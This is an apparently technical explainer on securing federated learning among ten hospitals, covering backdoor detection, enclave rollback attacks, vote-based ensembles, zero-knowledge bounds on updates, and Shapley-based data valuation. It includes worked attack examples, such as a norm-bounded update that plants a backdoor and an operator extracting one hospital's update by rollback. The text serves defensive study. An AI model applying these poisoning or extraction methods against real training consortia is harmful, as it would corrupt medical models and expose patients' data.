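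Clustering the votes protects against hostile hospitals, which can influence their enclaves' votes by supplying false data. If a simple majority decided the vote instead, and 49% of the voters were hostile, a single mistake by an honest voter could cause a poisoned model to be accepted.

CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model and rejected no benign ones in almost all tests, which used two standard sets of small images. The tests included a group of ten participants, four of them hostile, whose data had no classes in common, and a group of 100 participants, 49 of them hostile. The exception was the first round of training from a random starting point, when CrowdGuard accepted every model. The backdoor didn't take hold in that round, and CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model from the next round on.

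Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average in an enclave, 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor without one, and 12.8 seconds with a GPU. This is short compared with the time needed to train a large model, although large models would also take longer to check.

CrowdGuard assumes that fewer than half of the participants are hostile. Rieger and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew about the defence. Some trained their models to stay close to harmless ones, and others split into two groups with different amounts of poison, but CrowdGuard caught them all. Withstanding its designers' own attacks is weaker evidence than withstanding a serious attempt by someone else to break it. The attackers poisoned at least 10% of their data, while the tenth hospital might poison only 2.5% of its scans. A weaker backdoor would presumably leave a fainter trace in the inner layers.

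### Rolling back an aggregating enclave

Systems such as SEAR depend on an enclave run by an operator who may be hostile. The operator can drop messages on their way to the enclave, or restart the enclave from an old saved state, which is called a rollback. Attestation doesn't reveal either attack, because the enclave is still running the agreed code.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, show how an operator can use a rollback to extract one hospital's update. The enclave averages all ten updates and releases the result $G_1$. The operator then restores the earlier state, withholds the tenth hospital's update and has the enclave average the remaining nine, which gives $G_2$. The missing update is

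$$\Delta_{10}=10\,G_1-9\,G_2 .$$

In the example with nine values of 1.0 and one of 100, $G_1$ is 10.9 and $G_2$ is 1.0, so the operator gets $109-9=100$. Krum instead returns one hospital's complete update, and the operator can find out whose it is by leaving out hospitals one at a time.

The operator can also influence what the model learns by repeatedly excluding certain participants. In one experiment, the operator excluded everyone who had pictures of trucks. The model then recognised 12.5% of trucks, compared with 84.0% when DIST-FL protected the training. Wu and colleagues found that all five earlier enclave-based designs they examined allowed this biased selection, and four also allowed the replay attack.

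DIST-FL replaces the single aggregating server with $2f+1$ servers, each with an enclave, and tolerates up to $f$ malicious ones, such as one out of three. The leading server announces which updates it has received, and the others send it any that are missing. Aggregation can't begin until $f+1$ servers have confirmed the list, which ensures that at least one honest server has confirmed it. The enclave then records the encrypted result in a shared ledger that nobody can rewrite, and reveals the result only after the ledger confirms the entry. A server that restarts from an old state therefore can't produce a second result for the same round.

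Training took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds for a single enclave. An MPC version had reached only 39% after 2,097 seconds. The design assumes that attackers can't extract secrets from inside an enclave, and it relies on the aggregation rule to handle poisoned updates.

A group of ten hospitals could use a simpler protection against exclusion, in which the agreed code aggregates the updates only after all ten signed updates have arrived. But any hospital could then halt the training by not sending its update, whether deliberately or because of a faulty computer.

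### One model per hospital and a majority vote

Instead of combining updates, a consortium can train a separate model on each hospital's data and let the models vote. A hospital that poisons all of its scans then spoils one vote out of ten. SafeNet, the MPC system by Chaudhari and colleagues, works this way:

1. Each owner sets aside a tenth of its data for validation and trains a model on the rest.
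2. It splits both the model and the validation data into secret shares and sends them to the servers.
3. The servers test every model on everyone's validation data, without seeing either, and exclude models whose accuracy is below an agreed threshold.
4. When someone submits a new case, the remaining models vote, and the servers release the majority's answer.

For pooled data, an enclave could do all of this itself by training ten models with the agreed code, one on each hospital's upload.

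The guarantee comes from counting votes. If the leading answer has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up has $c_2$, the result is safe against

$$t=\left\lceil\frac{c_1-c_2}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

hostile owners. Suppose seven models vote "tumour" and three vote "healthy". Then $t=1$, because a single hostile hospital could at most change the vote to 6–4. Two could produce a tie. With a vote of 6–4 to begin with, $t=0$ and there is no guarantee. It makes no difference how the hostile hospital built its model or how well it hid the backdoor. However, the formula shows only that the answer is stable. Seven honest models can all be wrong.

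Chaudhari and colleagues trained models to recognise items of clothing, comparing SafeNet with ordinary training on the combined data of ten owners, one of them hostile. Accuracy was about 84% for both. A backdoor worked on every triggered image in the ordinary model and on none in SafeNet. The attack was more successful against SafeNet when it targeted images that were hard for the models to classify. It changed the answer on 32% of those images, because the honest votes were already divided, compared with all of them in the ordinary model.

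SafeNet's accuracy on handwritten digits was 88.7%, compared with 89.1% for the model trained on the pooled data. On a harder set of colour photographs, it was 62.8%, compared with 65%. The loss of accuracy is greater if the consortium wants every answer to be guaranteed. In the photograph test, SafeNet gave the right answer by a margin too large for one hostile owner to overturn for only 51.9% of images, and too large for two to overturn for 39.8%.

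The photograph test slightly favors the method because all the owners started from the same pre-trained network and adjusted only its last layer, which takes relatively little data. The ten hospitals want to train on more data than each has alone, but under this scheme each model learns from only one hospital's scans. Voting recovers part of the loss. On the photographs, a single owner's model averaged 54.0%, and SafeNet closed most of the gap between that and 65%.

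Rare diseases remain a problem, because if only the specialist hospital has scans of a certain tumour, nine models trained without any will outvote its model. When Chaudhari and colleagues gave each owner images of mostly one or two kinds of clothing, the models averaged 17% accuracy on the shared validation data, and the researchers advise against using SafeNet in such cases. The consortium would discover the problem before relying on the model.

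A vote among ten networks also takes longer than a prediction from one. In SafeNet, a prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, though sharing all but the last layer reduced the slowdown to a factor of 1.6.

Giving every hospital all ten models would be risky, because each model reflects only one hospital's patients and would reveal more about them than a joint model would. SafeNet therefore keeps the models hidden and answers queries. It can also add noise to the vote counts, which gives differential privacy for a hospital's entire contribution. With $\varepsilon=1$ per query, the noise would reverse a 7–3 vote about 14% of the time, and the total $\varepsilon$ would grow with every scan the hospitals submit.

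## Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

Some hospitals may not want to rely on an enclave, since its protection depends on the hardware's manufacturer and on nobody breaking into it. Cryptography gives them another way to check updates that secure aggregation hides. Each hospital commits to its update and proves in zero knowledge that the update passes a public test, and the server opens only the sum. The usual test is the size limit from norm clipping. A hospital whose update exceeds the limit can scale it down before proving that it is within bounds.

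### Proving the length of a committed update

A commitment is a short value that fixes the update without revealing it. For an update $x=(x_1,\dots,x_\ell)$ of whole numbers, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use

$$\mathrm{com}(x)=G_1^{x_1}\cdots G_\ell^{x_\ell}\,H^{r}.$$

The $G_j$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group, and $r$ is a random number that the hospital keeps secret. The factor $H^r$ hides the update. To find a different update with the same commitment, the hospital would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

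To prove that the update's length is at most $B$, the hospital uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. It finds whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ such that

$$a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2=B^2-\|x\|^2$$

and proves that its hidden numbers satisfy this equation. If $B=10$ and $x=(8,1)$, the four squares have to make up $100-65=35$, and $5^2+3^2+1^2+0^2$ does. If $x=(12,0)$, they would have to make up $-44$, which is impossible.

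However, the proof works modulo a large prime $q$, so negative numbers wrap around. If $q$ were only 10,007, then $-44$ would count as 9,963, which is $99^2+12^2+3^2+3^2$, and the oversized update would pass. The hospital must therefore also prove that no number is large enough to cause this. In the example, a limit of 28 on each number would rule out the 99. For this proof, the hospital reveals random combinations of the numbers with random masks added. If any number were far too large, some combination would almost certainly exceed its permitted range.

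### One training round

For the ten hospitals, a round of Armadillo would go like this:

1. The hospitals agree on $B$, and the server announces a new round. Each hospital trains the model, rounds its update to whole numbers and shortens it if necessary.
2. Hospital $i$ picks a random key $s_i$ and encrypts its update $x_i$ as $y_i=As_i+e_i+\Delta x_i$ modulo $q$. Here $A$ is a public table of random numbers, $e_i$ is random noise, and $\Delta$ is a public number large enough to keep the update distinguishable from the noise.
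3. It splits the key into shares and encrypts one for each member of a committee of participants. A few dishonest members can't reconstruct the key from their shares.
4. It sends the server the encrypted update and the shares, with commitments to the update, the key and each share. It adds proofs that all of these match and that $\|x_i\|\le B$.
5. The server drops any hospital whose proofs fail and forwards the others' shares to the committee. A member whose share doesn't match its commitment can prove this to the server, which then drops the sender.
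6. Each committee member adds up its shares from the remaining hospitals and sends the server the total. The server uses these totals to reconstruct the sum of the keys, even if some totals are missing or wrong.

The server then adds up the encrypted updates:

$$\sum_i y_i = A\sum_i s_i+\sum_i e_i+\Delta\sum_i x_i .$$

It subtracts $A\sum_i s_i$, rounds away the noise and divides by $\Delta$, which leaves the sum of the updates. It never learns any single hospital's key. The committee members refuse to take part if too few hospitals have sent updates, because a sum of very few updates would reveal too much about each one.

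Armadillo was designed for large numbers of phones, and its tests used a committee of 512 participants. Ten hospitals would need a simpler version in which each hospital shares its key with all the others. Ma and colleagues reject that version because the server's traffic grows with the square of the number of participants, but this growth hardly matters with only ten.

### How the systems differ

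RoFL and ACORN, both published in 2023, use similar proofs of size. ACORN has one version that only detects cheating and another that removes the cheaters. The table's entries for RoFL and ACORN come from Ma and colleagues, whose system competes with both. EIFFeL, an earlier system, supports a much wider range of tests.

| System | Tests it supports | Server assumed for privacy | If a participant cheats | Rounds of messages |
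|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any public test of a single update | May break the rules | Removes the update | 4 |
| RoFL | Size | May break the rules, but without a full proof | Stops the round | 6 |
| ACORN-detect | Size | May break the rules, but without a full proof | Stops the round | 7 |
| ACORN-robust | Size | Curious, but follows the rules | Removes the update | Usually 9–13 |
| Armadillo | Size | Curious, but follows the rules | Removes the update | 3 |

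"Size" covers both the length of the whole update and its largest entry. Stopping the round protects the model but lets one hostile hospital block training indefinitely by cheating in every round.

All five systems are meant to cope with participants that drop out, but Ma and colleagues found a flaw in ACORN-detect. If an honest participant disconnects between two particular steps, the server can't complete its check and has to stop. Their fix adds a round of messages, which the table includes.

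In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the participants check one another's proofs. Each hospital splits its update into shares for the others and encodes the test's multiplications in three polynomials. The first two hold the numbers to be multiplied and the third holds the results, so the product of the first two should equal the third. The other hospitals use their shares to check this at a random point, without seeing the update.

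EIFFeL works if fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious, which means at most two of ten hospitals. Participants whose messages go missing count towards the same limit, so EIFFeL could tolerate one malicious hospital and one with a broken connection, but not two of each. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a model to recognise handwritten digits in 2.4 seconds per round. The model was as accurate as one trained without poisoning. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the update and with the square of the number of participants, so EIFFeL suits small groups better than large ones.

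In Armadillo, each participant needed about 1.1 seconds of computation for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for one of 16,000, the largest size tested. Each participant sent 166 to 660 kilobytes. In simulations with 1,000 participants, a whole round took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. The figures for ACORN-robust are partly estimates, because its designers never implemented it.

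Most of that difference comes from waiting for slow phones in each additional round. Ten hospital servers with reliable connections would gain much less from Armadillo's three rounds, and each would do about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust.

The "curious" server in the table could do harm if it stopped following the rules. In ACORN-robust, it could falsely accuse an honest hospital of cheating and recover that hospital's update. In Armadillo, it could send a committee member the wrong commitment for an honest hospital's share, and the member's complaint would reveal the share. Both systems also rely on the server to carry out the size test.

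### A small update can still carry a backdoor

A valid size proof does not show how the update affects the model's behaviour. Suppose the model has two parameters. The first helps it recognise tumours, and the second determines how strongly a small mark on the scan makes it answer "healthy". The limit is $B=10$, and nine hospitals each send $(8,0)$.

The tenth hospital's proof fails if it sends $(6,800)$ but is valid if it sends $(6,8)$, which has a length of exactly 10. With $(6,8)$, the average is $(7.8,\,0.8)$, so tumour recognition improves almost as fast as before while the backdoor gains 0.8 each round. After ten rounds the backdoor has gained 8, and the honest updates have not reversed any of that gain.

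The limit still has some value, because without it the hospital could have planted the whole backdoor in one round. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which capping updates at the 90th percentile of honest updates' lengths nearly stopped attacks that rely on exaggerated updates, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks can evade size limits.

The proof also doesn't show that the update came from training, since a hospital could invent a short update and prove that it was short.

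### Why comparing directions costs more

A test of direction would catch $(6,8)$. Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The poisoned update's similarity to the honest direction $(1,0)$ is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude it. The tenth hospital could then send $(9,4)$, which has a length of 9.8 and a similarity of 0.91, but the backdoor would gain 0.4 per round instead of 0.8.

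The difficulty of such a test depends mainly on where the reference direction comes from. A hospital can prove a statement about its own update and a public reference without help, and EIFFeL could run this kind of test. But somebody has to supply the reference, as the server does in FLTrust. If the reference is the average of the hidden updates, no hospital knows it, so none can prove the comparison alone.

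*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this problem by letting the aggregating server see every update. The system protects the hospitals from a server that breaks the rules, but not from one that tries to learn about their data. Each hospital publishes commitments to its update on a board where nobody can delete or change entries, and gives the server the means to open them. The server averages the updates, compares each with that average, discards those below a threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes a proof that it did this correctly.

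Even though the server knows all the numbers, the proof is expensive. Calculating with fractions inside such proofs costs too much, so the system uses whole numbers and avoids division and square roots where it can. For an update $x$, reference $m$ and threshold $T$, it replaces the usual cosine formula with

$$\langle x,m\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad \langle x,m\rangle^2\ \ge\ T^2\,\|x\|^2\,\|m\|^2 .$$

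The squares produce very large numbers, which must not wrap around either. The proof also has to take the same steps whether an update passes or fails, because it conceals which hospitals the server rejected and how many. Attackers could otherwise use that feedback to get just above the threshold.

The average also stays hidden, so each hospital needs a separate commitment for every parameter instead of one for the whole update. Publishing the average would make the proofs less work but leak more information. Proofs for other robust rules would take even more work, because the median requires sorting ten values for every parameter and Krum requires the distances between all 45 pairs of hospitals.

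Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that with 100 participants and 100,000 parameters, the server would need about 108 seconds to produce the proof, and anyone could check it in 9 seconds. With 1,000 participants and a million parameters, producing the proof would take 30 minutes and checking it would take 14. The proofs take up hundreds of megabytes.

In the team's tests, using only provable operations reduced accuracy only slightly. On three datasets, with 10% to 40% of participants hostile, accuracy averaged 2.7 percentage points below that of a model trained without an attack. The gap was 2.8 points with the median, 4.1 with Krum and 1.8 with the team's earlier method, which is impractical to prove. But all six attacks were designed to reduce general accuracy, and the team did not test a backdoor, which is the harder case for the ten hospitals.

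### Checking and signing the inputs

Cosine similarity ignores length, so in the basic system each hospital first scales its update to a standard length, and the server checks that it has done so. A dishonest server could skip this check for a hospital it colludes with. An optional extension closes this gap by having each hospital prove that its scaled update has the right length. The estimated time is 16 seconds per hospital for 100,000 parameters and 156 seconds for a million.

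The server restores each accepted update's original length before the final average, and the extension doesn't limit that length. An update in a good direction could still be far too long, so the consortium would need a separate limit on length.

Lesaignoux and colleagues also outline a way to authenticate the inputs, but they did not build it or estimate its overhead. Each hospital would sign its commitments together with the session and round number. Anyone verifying the server's proof would check that it covered every validly signed submission, so the server couldn't leave a hospital out, replace its update or reuse an old one. Some aggregating enclaves let a dishonest operator selectively exclude participants, which this scheme would prevent.

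Ordinary signatures reveal who took part in each round. The paper suggests using group signatures instead, which show that a member signed but not which one, and still expose anyone who submits twice in a round. In the version it proposes, nobody can later identify the signer. Ten hospitals that already know one another would gain little from this anonymity and would lose a record that could help them trace a fault.

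### Proofs compared with an enclave

An enclave could run the same size test on the decrypted updates. The hospitals would then have to trust the manufacturer and the attestation, and protect the enclave against rollback. With proofs, they rely on mathematical assumptions instead, but they still need a limit on how many participants collude. Armadillo also requires the server to follow the protocol, which is a strong assumption if the hospitals avoided an enclave because they distrusted the operator. EIFFeL requires less trust in the server, but tolerates only two hostile hospitals out of ten.

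Checking an update's length in the enclave is much faster than proving that it is within the limit. An ordinary processor can measure the length of an update with 16,000 numbers in well under a millisecond, whereas the proof took about two seconds in Ma and colleagues' tests. Many image models have millions of parameters. If Armadillo's computation time kept growing in proportion to the size of the update, an update with ten million numbers would take each hospital about two and a half hours per round on a single processor core. Ma and colleagues consider very large models outside the system's scope.

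An enclave can also run almost any test, including the median, Krum and CrowdGuard's trial of each model on real scans. The consortium can change the test by agreeing on new code. With proofs, every new test needs a design that keeps the amount of computation manageable.

Proofs are most practical when the hospitals train only a small part of a model. If they start from a pre-trained network and adjust only a last layer with 512 inputs and two outputs, each update has 1,026 numbers. Armadillo's computation for an update of that size takes about a second, so the hospitals could use the proofs in every round.

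## Measuring what each contributor's data is worth

An update can satisfy every limit on its size without improving the model. Contribution valuation gives each contributor a score for how much its data improved the joint model. A consortium can use the scores to divide its income or to identify whose data make the model worse. Scores may also deter free-riding, benefiting from the joint model while supplying little of use. Free-riding is tempting here because each of the ten hospitals expects a copy of the model whatever it uploads.

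### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let $v(S)$ be the test accuracy of a model trained on the data of a set $S$ of contributors, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ contributors. The leave-one-out value of contributor $i$ is the accuracy that the model loses without its data:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Suppose A and B hold the same data and C holds different data. A model trained on A's or B's data alone scores 60, and one trained on C's alone scores 50. Training on A's and B's data together also gives 60, while combining C's data with A's, B's or both gives 90. C's leave-one-out value is 30. A and B each get 0 because either can replace the other, although removing both would lower the score by 40 points.

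The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this problem. A contributor's Shapley value is the improvement it brings when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 40 | 50 |
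| Average | 26.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 |

The averages add up to 90, so they divide the whole score. The general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed using the Shapley value to measure the worth of training data. They show that, apart from a constant factor, it is the only formula with three properties they consider fair: data that never affect performance get zero, interchangeable contributors get equal values, and the value of data over several test cases is the sum of their values on each one. They don't recommend paying people exactly what the formula gives, though.

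The formula uses $v(S)$ for every subset, which means training a separate model on each one. Ten hospitals have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and every additional hospital doubles the number. If training on all 100,000 scans takes six hours, and smaller sets take proportionally less time, the exact calculation would take about four months on the same machine, compared with two and a half days for leave-one-out values.

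### Posing as two contributors

Without B, A would get 50 and C would get 40. If A can register a second identity and submit its data again as B, its total rises to 53.3 even though the model hasn't improved, and the extra 3.3 comes from C. With more copies, C's value keeps falling towards 30, which is what C adds when everyone else has already joined. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an earlier example in which one of two equal sellers raises its share from a half to two thirds by copying its data once.

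The Banzhaf value gives every subset equal weight:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

In the example, the Banzhaf values are 25 each for A and B and 35 for C. A party posing as both A and B gets 50, the same as it would get under one name, and a third identity would cut its total to 37.5. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues analyse this difference in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020), for cases where additional data bring diminishing returns and exact copies add nothing. But the Banzhaf values add up to only 85. If the consortium scales them up to distribute all 90, the party with two identities gets 52.9, which is again more than it would get under one name.

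Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley formula exactly for all registered identities and remove the incentive to register false ones. They also simulated eight contributors with 60 records each. The table shows a cheating contributor's total payment as a multiple of what it would have received by being honest.

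| What the contributor does | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf, unscaled | Shapley after grouping similar records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its data among three identities | 0.41 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 |
| Also duplicates records | 0.35 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Supplies wrong labels | −0.26 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The leave-one-out figures varied widely between runs. Grouping similar records before scoring stopped contributors from profiting by duplicating data, but not by splitting it, since the three parts of a split dataset have no records in common. Grouping also requires a suitable similarity threshold, which differed between images and text. If the threshold is too loose, the program treats honest contributors' records as copies of one another, and in one test this made splitting even more profitable.

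In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) calculate a Shapley value for each record and add up the values of each contributor's records, so a contributor can't change its total by splitting its records among several identities. The method doesn't address duplicate records, so an enclave would have to remove them first.

Ten hospitals that have signed a contract can't easily add a fake eleventh. But a hospital group with three sites may have good reasons to register each one separately, and it would probably gain from doing so. The consortium should therefore decide who counts as one contributor before it calculates any scores.

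*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes a participation fee instead. Each party pays according to how much better the joint model is than the one it could train alone, and the market divides the fees using Shapley values. A party that creates a false identity must pay the fee for that identity too, which cancels the gain from it under the proof's assumptions. The fee also discourages free-riding, because a hospital with useless data gains most from the joint model and so pays most.

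### Reducing the number of training runs

Ghorbani and Zou developed faster ways to estimate Shapley values, as did Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. The simplest is to use a random sample of the orders. Twenty random orders of the ten hospitals would need fewer than 200 trained models instead of 1,023. Ghorbani and Zou also stop partway through an order once the model is about as accurate as one trained on the full pool, and count the remaining contributors' improvements as zero.

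Sampling helps much more when valuing thousands of records than when valuing a few organisations. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, tried three common estimation methods with five participants. Two skipped no models, so they saved almost no time, and the third saved some time but made large errors.

In federated learning, the server can avoid retraining. It already has each hospital's update, so it can average the updates from any subset of hospitals and test the resulting model. Adding up the scores from every round gives a federated version of the Shapley value. The server still has to test 1,023 combinations per round, but testing a model is usually much faster than training one.

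Gradient-based methods estimate a record's influence from the direction in which it moves the parameters. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on record $i$, $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small training step on that record changes the test loss by about

$$-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_{\text{test}}.$$

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to estimate Shapley values while the model trains. A record gets a positive score if it pushes the parameters in a direction that lowers the test loss. The fastest version adds almost no running time, which made it possible to value a large model's pretraining data. The enclave could add up these scores for each hospital, but it would have to remove duplicates first, because two copies of a scan have the same gradient and would each get credit.

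The method was designed for plain stochastic gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that it doesn't apply directly to Adam, a widely used and more elaborate training algorithm.

The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides recent valuation methods for language models into faster approximations and substitutes that need no training. One substitute is to ask a language model to predict the scores a gradient-based method would give. *FedMark-FM* (2026) estimates values from summaries of each contributor's data, such as the mix of topics, and concentrates its sampling on cases where an error would matter most, such as large payments. A dishonest contributor could send a false summary, so attested code would need to produce the summaries.

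Paying contributors by volume is much simpler than measuring what their data is worth, but it rewards them for padding their data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) compares row and token counts with scores based on usefulness and includes a test with padded data.

### Finding mislabelled data

Wrong labels usually make a model worse, so records with very low values are good candidates for checking. Ghorbani and Zou tested this on one email dataset and two image datasets, after mislabelling 600 of the 3,000 emails and 100 of the 1,000 images in each image set. Checking records from the lowest Shapley value up found the errors soonest in all three. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well for one model, but were about as useful as checking at random for the other two.

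*Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (2020) found the same pattern in chest X-rays. The 100 lowest-valued images contained many more labelling errors than the 100 highest-valued or 100 chosen at random. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) flagged the lowest-valued tenth of records in 13 datasets. Banzhaf values gave the best overall results, ahead of Shapley and leave-one-out values.

Removing low-value data can also improve a model when nobody rechecks the labels. Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier on 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from an internet search and tested it on images that specialists had taken and labelled. Removing the training images with negative values and giving extra weight to the more valuable ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%.

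At least 10% of the labels were wrong in Ghorbani and Zou's tests, whereas the ten hospitals' pool might have a far lower share of errors (250 bad scans would be 0.25%). The enclave could still add the lowest-valued scans to each hospital's private list of flagged scans.

### Scoring data that nobody may see

A central enclave can calculate any of these scores. Ohrimenko and colleagues propose Intel's SGX for their market, with hospitals as one example. Most of the computing time would go to the many training runs, since CrowdGuard's timings suggest that the enclave itself adds comparatively little.

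Without an enclave, it is unclear who should value the data. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces*, point out that a buyer who has seen the data no longer needs to pay for them, while sellers who run the valuation can tailor their data to it. They use MPC for the valuation. Training many models under MPC would take too long, so the buyer trains a small network in advance to predict how accurate a model would be if trained on a given dataset, and only the prediction runs under MPC.

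The protocol also prevents a seller from submitting good data for valuation and delivering worse data later. The buyer receives an encrypted copy of the scored data along with the score, and the seller has to reveal the key to get paid. However, the buyer needs an unencrypted sample to train the predictor. About 5% of each seller's data was enough in the tests, but hospitals probably couldn't hand over even that much.

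Zheng and colleagues protect both the models and the test data in federated learning. Their first system uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. A faster one encrypts the models and splits the test data between two servers. It can also skip testing a combined model on any image that both of its component models classified correctly. Skipping these tests never causes errors for linear classifiers, and rarely did for the neural networks they tried.

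*ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a dishonest operator. In its example, several hospitals sell data for \$1 million, and the operator quietly moves 5% of the payout from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital can't recalculate the data-value scores because it can't see the other hospitals' data. With ZK-Value, the hospitals and the buyer commit to their data in advance, and the operator proves in zero knowledge that the scores follow from those data. To keep the proof short, the system scores the data by their value to a simple classifier that compares similar records, so the scores may not match the data's value to the consortium's actual model.

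| System | Who can read the data | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | The buyer, but only the sample | 2,000 small images per seller | Up to 5 hours within one country, 16 across borders |
| Zheng and colleagues, one server | Only their owners | Five participants, digit recognition | 76 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues, two servers | Only their owners, if the servers don't collude | The same | 11 hours, or 3 with skipping |
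| The same calculation without encryption | The server | The same | 17 minutes |
| ZK-Value | The operator | 12 standard datasets | Seconds to minutes to prove, under 5 seconds to check |

Ten participants have 33 times as many combinations as five, so the 11 hours would become about 15 days. Running the training rounds in parallel would shorten this considerably. Zheng and colleagues also assume that everyone follows the protocol, which is a strong assumption for a system meant to expose bad contributors.

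### Earning a high score without good data

Many federated systems have no access to a hospital's data, so they score the hospital by how closely its update resembles the joint model. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) show in *ACE* that a free-rider can exploit this by predicting the next joint model from earlier ones and sending an update that matches the prediction. The attack worked against all five scoring methods they tested, although the free-rider's own data were poor. The joint model remained accurate, so its performance wouldn't reveal the free-rider. None of the six countermeasures they tried was adequate.

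This attack isn't possible in a central enclave, where hospitals don't submit updates. But a free-rider could still upload a public collection of scans that the other hospitals could have downloaded themselves. If the collection improves the model, its Shapley value is positive, and the consortium pays the free-rider for it.

Backdoors are a more serious problem. Suppose the tenth hospital sends 9,750 good scans and 250 with a trigger. The good scans give the hospital a high score, and the 250 barely lower it because test accuracy stays almost the same. If the consortium then gives high-scoring hospitals more weight in training, it strengthens the backdoor.

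Scores that don't depend on accuracy can be better at finding poisoned records. *LAVA* (2023) values data by their distance from a trusted validation set. In one backdoor test, at least 80% of the poisoned records were among the 20% it ranked lowest, while the Shapley-based methods did much worse. But a hospital with unusual patients could also score low, because its data could be far from the validation set. The same paper describes a clean-label attack on only 0.1% of the images as especially hard to detect.

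### Who chooses the test set

Suppose a specialist hospital's scans raise the detection rate for a rare tumour from 20% to 80%. If the tumour appears in 1% of the test scans, overall accuracy rises by only 0.6 percentage points. If that share is 10%, accuracy rises by 6 points, and the hospital earns roughly ten times as much for the same data.

A contributor's data can have a negative score because its patients are unusual. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was clearly negative. Older people were more likely to develop the disease in the data as a whole, but age made no significant difference among Nottingham's patients. The researchers suspect that this mismatch caused the low score. A consortium that fined contributors for negative values would have fined Nottingham, perhaps because its patients were unusual.

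Whoever supplies the test set has considerable power over the payments. In Tian and colleagues' market, the buyer supplies it. Tian and colleagues gave one of eight sellers deliberately distorted images and found that the measured value of that seller's data rose as they added more such images to the test set. If each hospital supplies part of the test set, as in Zheng and colleagues' system, a hospital can choose test scans that resemble its own training data. The consortium could reduce this advantage by leaving out a hospital's own test scans when scoring that hospital.

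*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that valuing data during a single training run requires having the test data before training starts. If a hospital sees the test scans before it uploads its own data, it can submit close copies of them and earn an inflated score. All the hospitals should therefore commit to their training data first, and the test set should stay hidden in the enclave.

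### What scores reveal about other contributors

Each score depends on every contributor's data, so it can reveal something about the others' data. In the earlier example, A's Shapley value falls from 50 to 26.7 when B joins, while C's falls only from 40 to 36.7. A can guess from its own score alone that the newcomer has very similar data. ZK-Value shows each contributor only its own scores, but that wouldn't prevent A from making this guess. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their final scores can reveal information even though the calculation is encrypted.

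*Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (2022) presents a differentially private way to calculate the scores, mainly from small subsets of the data. This can protect individual scans, but in a consortium of ten hospitals, the noise needed to hide one hospital's entire influence could easily exceed the differences in value that decide the payments.

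## Signing data where it is created

Someone at the tenth hospital may edit a scan or change its label before it reaches the enclave. The enclave's authenticity check can't detect this, because it covers the scan only from the upload onwards. If the scanner signs each scan at creation, the protection starts much earlier. A signature shows where a record came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. It can still stop some attacks that are hard to detect by examining the data.

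To sign a scan, the scanner computes a hash of it and processes the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this private key signed exactly this scan. The check fails if even one pixel has changed.

### One scan from the scanner to the enclave

1. The scanner signs the image together with the time, its own serial number and a number for the scan.
2. A radiologist reads the scan and signs a statement containing the scan's hash, the label, the date and the radiologist's identity.
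3. The hospital signs the whole record to show that it is contributing it. It then encrypts the scan, the label and the signatures, and uploads them.
4. After the usual attestation, the enclave decrypts the record and checks the signatures against a list of public keys that the ten hospitals have agreed on.
5. The enclave discards any record that fails and trains on the rest.

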